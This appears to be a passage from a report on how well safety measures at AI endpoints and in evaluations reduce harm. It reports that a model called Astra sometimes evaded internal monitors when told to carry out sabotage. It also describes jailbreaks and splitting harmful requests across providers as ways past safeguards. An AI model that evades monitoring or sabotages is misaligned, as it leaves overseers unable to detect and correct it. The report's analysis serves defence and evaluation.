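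The response is to contain the test itself. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reassessed how it designs its tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluations. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, and now monitors every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. OpenAI has also been reviewing how it and outside testers should agree on the scope of a test, the lowering of safeguards and the conditions for stopping.

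One weakness of monitoring here is that it partly relies on reading the model's reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading them in some tests. In most of these tests, someone had told the model to hide, and OpenAI also found that Astra violates security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, a test environment should be safe even if the monitor detects nothing, for example because the agent has no route to the internet and so can't attack a stranger's server.

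### Which harms the measures reduce most and least

The table ranks kinds of harm by the share that the measures at an endpoint probably prevent.

| Rank | Kind of harm | Reduction | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent's forbidden actions | Very large | Ordinary software can block them whatever the model writes |
| 2 | Dangerous help for unskilled people | Large at well-defended endpoints | Few will spend hours on a jailbreak or risk their account |
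| 3 | Dangerous help for experts | Moderate in biology, smaller in cybersecurity | Experts find jailbreaks, and defenders need much of the same information about hacking |
| 4 | Harm split over many requests | Small, unless one account sends them all | No provider sees the whole pattern |
| 5 | Confident errors and bad advice | Very small without a separate check of the facts | No rule is broken |
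| 6 | Harm from a provider's own tests | Close to none | The public safeguards may be off, so protection depends on containment |
| 7 | Misuse of downloaded models | None | The requests never reach an endpoint |

The top and bottom of this ranking are fairly certain because they follow from who controls the software. The order in between is a judgement. AISI has measured how long experts need to break a safeguard, but that doesn't show how many people give up, and a plan split between five providers would leave little evidence to count. The second-place ranking also depends on which endpoint a person uses, because AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and an unskilled attacker will eventually try one.

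Ranking harmful outputs by total harm rather than frequency could give quite a different order. Wrong answers are far more common than attacks, but one successful attack on a power grid could do more damage than years of bad advice about backup software.
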